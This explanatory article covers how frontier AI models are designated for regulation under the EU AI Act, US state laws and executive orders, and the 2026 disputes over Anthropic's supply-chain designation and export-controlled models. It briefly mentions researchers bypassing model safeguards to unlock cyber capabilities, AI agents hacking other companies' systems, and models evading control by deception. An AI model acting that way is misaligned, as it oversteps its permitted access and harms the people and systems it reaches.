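# Designating frontier AI systems by threshold: licensing, restriction and the risks of a security framing

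## How AI systems and developers are designated

In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, designation means putting a model, or the company that develops it, into a legal class that carries special duties or limits. An official can designate a model by name, or a legislature can set a measurable threshold in advance and presume that every model past it belongs to the class. The aim is to apply these rules only to the few systems that might do large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

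Designated systems are mostly "frontier" models, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. That list changes every few months, so lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need more stable criteria. Since 2023 they have tried the amount of computing used to train a model, its scores on dangerous tasks, the size of the company behind it, and the discretion of an agency. The first measure was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, followed by the European Union (EU) AI Act in 2024 and then by statutes in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a federal class that depends on a secret test.

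### The parts of a designation

A designation has six parts: the thing it applies to, the trigger, the authority that decides, the evidence, the consequences and the way it can be lifted. A case from online platform law shows how they fit together. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act, which is separate from its AI law. The trigger was ChatGPT's reported user count of more than 45 million a month in the EU, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The Commission also had to judge whether a chatbot that sometimes searches the web is a search engine, and it decided that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as one. OpenAI then had four months, until January 2027, to meet extra duties on risks to minors, elections,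 public security and several other areas.

Rules written for AI usually apply to a model or a developer rather than a service. If they apply to a class of models, designation has to be repeated at each release, and somebody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A class of developers changes less from year to year, but it includes a large company's harmless models along with the worrying ones, and it leaves out a small company with one alarming model.

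Most of the evidence for a designation comes from the developer, because it knows how much computing power it used and what its internal tests found. The EU has a procedure for reconsidering a designation, but Executive Order 14409 does not.

### Three kinds of threshold, and official judgement

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators mainly for practical reasons. Nobody can train a large model without compute, a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and an outsider can check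 it afterwards. Training above the threshold is also expensive enough that universities and small firms stay below it without a special exemption. The article recommends using the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and pairing it with a mechanism for updating it.

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, for instance in cyberattack or weapons biology, above which a rule applies. It addresses regulators' concerns more directly than a compute threshold does, but somebody has to build a test good enough to base a legal rule on. The result also comes late, because a developer can forecast its compute from a budget but can't test a model until it at least partly exists.

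An entity threshold is based on a developer's annual revenue or research spending rather than on any single model. An accountant can determine whether a company has crossed it. New York's entity threshold is $500 million in annual revenue.

The remaining trigger is official judgement, where an agency weighs several factors and decides whether to designate. This can catch a model that falls below every numerical threshold, as intended, but it makes the outcome harder for a developer to predict. Most regimes combine triggers. The EU uses a compute threshold and official judgement, and New York uses compute and revenue.

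### What follows, from mild to severe

The lightest consequence is notification, in which the developer tells an authority that a model exists and has met the trigger. Registration puts the developer on a standing register. Disclosure goes further and requires it to publish or hand over information such as its safety procedures or incident records. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what it claimed. A developer under any of these duties can still train and release any model at any time, and is penalized only for failing to report, making false statements or breaching its other duties.

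Licensing reverses that default by making it unlawful to train, release or export the model until an authority gives permission, so official delay now holds up the developer. Restriction, which limits who may have the model or what it may do, is stricter than licensing, and prohibition is the strictest measure.

The order of these duties from light to heavy is rough, because a licence that an agency routinely grants in a week may cost a company less than a yearly audit, and a restriction on one function may cost less than either. The lighter duties also help authorities apply the heavier ones, since an authority cannot restrict a model it does not know about.

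| Regime | Status | Applies to | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | Heaviest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Model | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | European Commission | Notification, model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | Restriction, withdrawal or recall after release |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Model | 10^26 FLOP | The order itself; developers report | Reports to the federal government | Disclosure |
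| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer and its frontier models | 10^26 FLOP | Statute | Public safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developer and its frontier models | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Statute; a new state office oversees it | Registration, public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure |
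| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Statutory definition | Statute | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits from 2028 | Audit |
| Executive Order 14409 | Since June 2026 | Model | Classified cyber-capability threshold | Director of the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days of government access, joint choice of early users | None that binds the developer |

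### The European Union

The EU has the most elaborate procedure of the group. Its AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, and the lower tier is very broad. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The figure is only indicative, and it can mislead in both directions. A model that does nothing but transcribe speech stays outside the tier even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the line belongs inside if it turns out to handle a wide range of tasks. The Commission conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and kept it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. (A "provider", in the Act's vocabulary, is roughly the company that develops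 a model and puts it on the market.)

The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if evaluators establish, using technical tools and benchmarks, that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

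The 10^25 FLOP threshold is part of the capability route. Above it, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, without requiring a benchmark first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the threshold is a fixed number. By June 2025 it no longer singled out the most advanced models, since at least 30 models had passed it, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites.

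*Article 52*, from the same European Commission service, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A laboratory that budgets 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run knows in advance that the finished model will cross the threshold, so on the natural reading the two weeks start well before the model is finished. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Commission's final guidelines with an earlier working paper, also states that notification may be due before training ends.

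The provider may try to rebut the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. Orrick notes that the provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments unpersuasive, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

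The other route is designation in the narrow sense, which the Commission may undertake on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It may also designate a model that it discovers itself after the provider failed to notify it. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, and in its published questions and answers the Commission gives as examples capability evaluation results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Elsewhere, in an answer about AI agents, it adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. So a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP could enter the tier because it works unsupervised and millions of people use it.

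A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 sets no expiry date for designations, so a model that seemed dangerous in 2026 but is ordinary by 2028 keeps its status until the Commission grants the provider's request or changes the criteria.

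Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. By early December 2026 the Commission appeared to have published neither the list nor any decision designating a model on its own judgement. Designation after an expert alert could hardly have happened much earlier, because the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a technical amendment that needs no new law, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments made that month by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

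Providers of new general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for breaches during the first year. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

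The strongest of these powers is in *Article 93*, again in the European Commission's text. The Commission may request a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". A request for mitigation measures must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall has no such condition of its own, which is a little odd, since one would expect it to be harder to trigger. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

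The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered the safety and security of models, including independent outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special duties. The systemic-risk class therefore has practical effects, even though the public cannot look up who is in it.

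Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access of this kind is enough. She argues that the Office has little control over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is strongest for capability evidence, because two companies' safety evaluations may differ in almost every respect that matters, whereas a compute count is at least the same kind of number at every company.

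### The United States before 2026, and the states

Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the later European figure. Developers above it only had to report to the federal government. The dangers Biden listed included models that help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber operations, or evade human control by deception. The threshold existed only by executive order, so a president could end it at will, and Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

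California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold, in February 2024. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The bill included a rule for when a modified model becomes a new one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a covered model would have become a separate covered model if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose) with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With less than that, it would have counted as a derivative of the original.

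California's next attempt, SB 53, became law and has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to maintain and publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Large developers must register through a state portal by the same date, and a new office known as DIGIT will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with roughly 3 percent under the European maximum. Officials have not explained how they would act against a company that fails to register, and a spokesperson declined to give details.

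Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits, which Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, says are annual and start in 2028. Connecticut's requirements are more limited, covering internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and Sexton notes that neither has the EU's explicit power to add a model based on a qualitative assessment. A developer that achieves dangerous capabilities with a smaller training run is therefore outside both laws, even if officials understand what it has built. Sexton would like Congress to create a federal version of that power, which would apply nationwide and could draw on the government's own testing centre. Members of both parties have proposed mandatory audits, evaluations before deployment and ways of shutting down dangerous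 systems. Tam reports that none of these proposals had become law as of November 2026.

### Executive Order 14409, Section 3

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government networks. Section 3 created the class of "covered frontier models" and gave the responsible departments 60 days, until 1 August, to work out how the class would operate.

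They were to start with a classified benchmarking process to test models for advanced cyber capabilities. The government uses this process to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to setting the threshold. The section doesn't state outright who applies the threshold to a particular model, although the NSA would be the obvious candidate.

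Developers take part through a voluntary framework, under which a company can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The company has little chance of working this out alone, because the test is secret and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". A European provider, by contrast, can calculate its own compute and tell whether its model meets the threshold.

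If the model does qualify, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", a group of early users. The order does not specify how long the partners have access before the public does. The government and the company then choose the partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under an earlier section, CISA helps agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered frontier models where appropriate. The label therefore marks a model as useful to defenders as well as dangerous, which is unusual among the designations in the table.

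Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The disclaimer is clearly worded, but it covers only "this section", and Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws already give to departments and agencies. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order. The order also contains no procedure for reassessment.

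The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists several ways this could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities could also become targets for attackers.

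### Permission and disclosure

None of the AI-specific rules described here requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Biden's order, SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure, and Illinois adds an outside check on what developers disclose. Disclosure is optional under Executive Order 14409. The EU comes closest to controlling release because the Commission can seek to have a model withdrawn from the market, but a provider that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for a reply before launching.

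The distinction between licensing and other forms of oversight is less clear in practice. A company that hopes to sell to federal agencies may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" 30-day review, and a European provider that knows a recall is possible may prefer to resolve any concerns with the AI Office beforehand. A developer can still resist these pressures without breaking a licensing rule.

Actual permission requirements come from older laws not written with language models in mind. Under US export controls, the Commerce Department can send an individual company an "is-informed letter" telling it that it now needs a licence to export specified items. The government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, which led to the suspension of a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider that suspension alongside the order's voluntary design.

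Powers of that kind usually come with an appeal to national security. A few terms from security studies help in judging such appeals. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Exceptional measures are actions outside the ordinary rules of law-making, disclosure or review that their supporters defend by pointing to the threat.

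Pre-emptive action targets a harm that the actor believes is imminent, as when a state strikes an army massing on its border. Preventive action targets a later harm that the actor fears but that may never happen, as when a state bombs a rival's half-built reactor years before it could produce a weapon.

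## How the United States used designations in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration used two older bodies of law against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company itself a supply-chain risk under procurement law. In June the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Officials relied on judgement in both cases, with no threshold that the company could have checked beforehand.

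### The quarrel over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

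In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be relied on for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the military must be free to use a model for any lawful purpose, and that no supplier should be able to veto its operations.

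Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in her ruling for the California court that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the second assumes that the military needs the company.

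Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X, and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal paperwork on 3 March.

### Two statutes and a four-page memorandum

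Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Secretary may exclude a supplier from contracts for such systems, but he must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second statute, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Much of the litigation was about those words.

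Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operational decisions, used the press against the Pentagon during negotiations and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

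Whatever one thinks of the memorandum, a military that builds a weapon or a planning system around one supplier's model needs to know that the model will work when it is needed. Joel Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that courts should review national security claims, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

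Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared, because once it hands over a finished model it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not drift by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to a red line. The questioning of an operation consisted of a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

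The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a comparison of the two cases that followed by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. The case in Lin's court covered the designation under section 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, covered the designation under section 4713.

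| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocks both orders and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and makes the relief permanent |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

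In April the D.C. Circuit mostly weighed the harms, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's description of the financial risk.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her best evidence came from the government's own files. Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason for the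 designation was that it did not trust the company.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Nothing in section 3252 allowed Hegseth to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims, about the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

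In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that section 4713 requires no bad motive. On his reading, training Claude not to perform certain tasks is enough for Anthropic to "manipulate" how the product works. He thought it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He found no retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

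The statutes differ enough that both courts could be right about the law, but the courts disagree more about the facts. Lin found that public criticism led to the punishment, while Katsas found that a refusal in negotiations did. Lin also described the military usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the majority relied on the company's ability to enforce such limits through training. The evidence for the majority's point looks weak. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

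Katsas's definition could also apply well beyond Anthropic, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a power long associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to any domestic company whose restrictions hinder the government.

Anthropic's loss matters more to military contractors than its win, because the section 4713 designation remains in force and the company's products must stay out of Pentagon work. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but that figure included the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

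On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. By early December, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case.

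### From Mythos Preview to the June letter

On 7 April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave selected organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it within weeks. Officials could distrust Anthropic and still want its best model, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it was working so closely with a company it called an intolerable risk.

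Mythos Preview also changed White House policy on new models. In May, officials drafted and then abandoned an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the period to a voluntary 30 days. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards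 and access the models' full cyber capabilities.

That warning is the core of the government's case. If the report was accurate, a model already on sale could help a foreign intelligence service find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks, and each further day of access carried some risk. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record gave the department a factual basis to see a danger from foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

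The letter applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all users. It said it could not block foreign persons alone at such short notice. The rule depended on citizenship and legal residence, which an AI company does not normally check. A filter based on location would have let through a foreign student in Ohio and locked out an American working in Berlin. Business accounts are even harder to screen, because one customer may have hundreds of employees of many nationalities whom Anthropic has never identified. Under the letter, answering a single prompt from someone it covered would have been an unlicensed export.

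### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

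The regulation is a poor fit for a letter this broad, which put a lawyer in Toronto under the same requirement as a Chinese intelligence officer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's executive power blog, adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the bureau used these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

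The department had also never before treated an AI model as a controlled item. The closest earlier attempt was a Biden-era rule of January 2025 on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Export law covers commodities, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the drawings for a jet engine. Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves but did not identify any other item that they were needed to develop, produce or use.

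Treating remote access as an export was also new, and probably the more important change. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and get answers over the internet, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using cloud software this way is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks that power.

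The letter relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. But a release normally has to reveal the technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release.

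The Harvard essay considers the department's possible reply that access to a model could eventually amount to a transfer, because a group of users could ask it an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay sees no reason to treat distillation differently. The department's argument also applies much better to a rival laboratory sending millions of automated queries than to an accountant asking a single question.

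Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that a single answer from the model might count as technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But the letter named two models, and nobody could say in advance which of their future answers would qualify.

### Exemption, withdrawal and a lawsuit

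Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not apply to Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department withdrew the controls.

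By then a customer had sued to have the directive cancelled. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed the case on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and that using a model is not the same as receiving its technology. It also argued that Fable and its output are "informational materials", a category that Congress has shielded from presidential sanctions powers.

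The court may never decide these questions, because the directive that Legion wanted it to cancel no longer exists. The department can still use the same reasoning again, and Mayer Brown warns that this reasoning could extend to other AI models and to cloud products that find software vulnerabilities. The firm also describes a narrower approach, in which the department would publish the technical parameters that concern it so that every developer would know them in advance.

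### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

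No law required OpenAI to wait, and nobody has published a letter threatening it. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI waited because it had just watched the government take two of a competitor's models off the market. That is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, and OpenAI may also have wanted early feedback from defenders or good relations with a government that buys its products. The think tank also argues more broadly that a request of this kind, coming after the June letter and followed by an official go-ahead, works in practice as a licence. OpenAI kept the legal right to refuse, which a licensing law would have taken away, but the consequences of refusing are not publicly known.

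The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June might have cleared some of this up. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not find out which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. But the complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on his politics, since a developer deciding whether to take part would want the same answers.

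### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Pressure for government action grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Amodei called for slower development of new models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" and has repeatedly called warnings against AI a hoax.

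On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary White House accord with the heads of six technology companies. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord resembles the audit duty in Illinois's law, but no statute backs it, so no court can fine a company for ignoring it. It also doesn't designate anyone, because it covers only the companies that chose to sign and contains no trigger that would bring in others.

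Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he now prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, whose memorandum had called Anthropic a hostile party seven months earlier.

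The choice of Clayton puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, but the declared aim is to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role of the federal government. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

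## The case for licensing as ordinary safety regulation

Airliners, nuclear plants and new medicines need official permission before anyone may sell or run them, and few people regard that as an emergency measure. Supporters of licensing want the same routine treatment for frontier AI. A developer past some threshold would submit its safety evidence to an authority and wait for a decision. If the law stated the test in advance, the developer would be less likely to face surprises like Lutnick's letter in June.

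### The argument of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is still the fullest version of the case. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the proposed checks would take place before anyone knew what the model could do.

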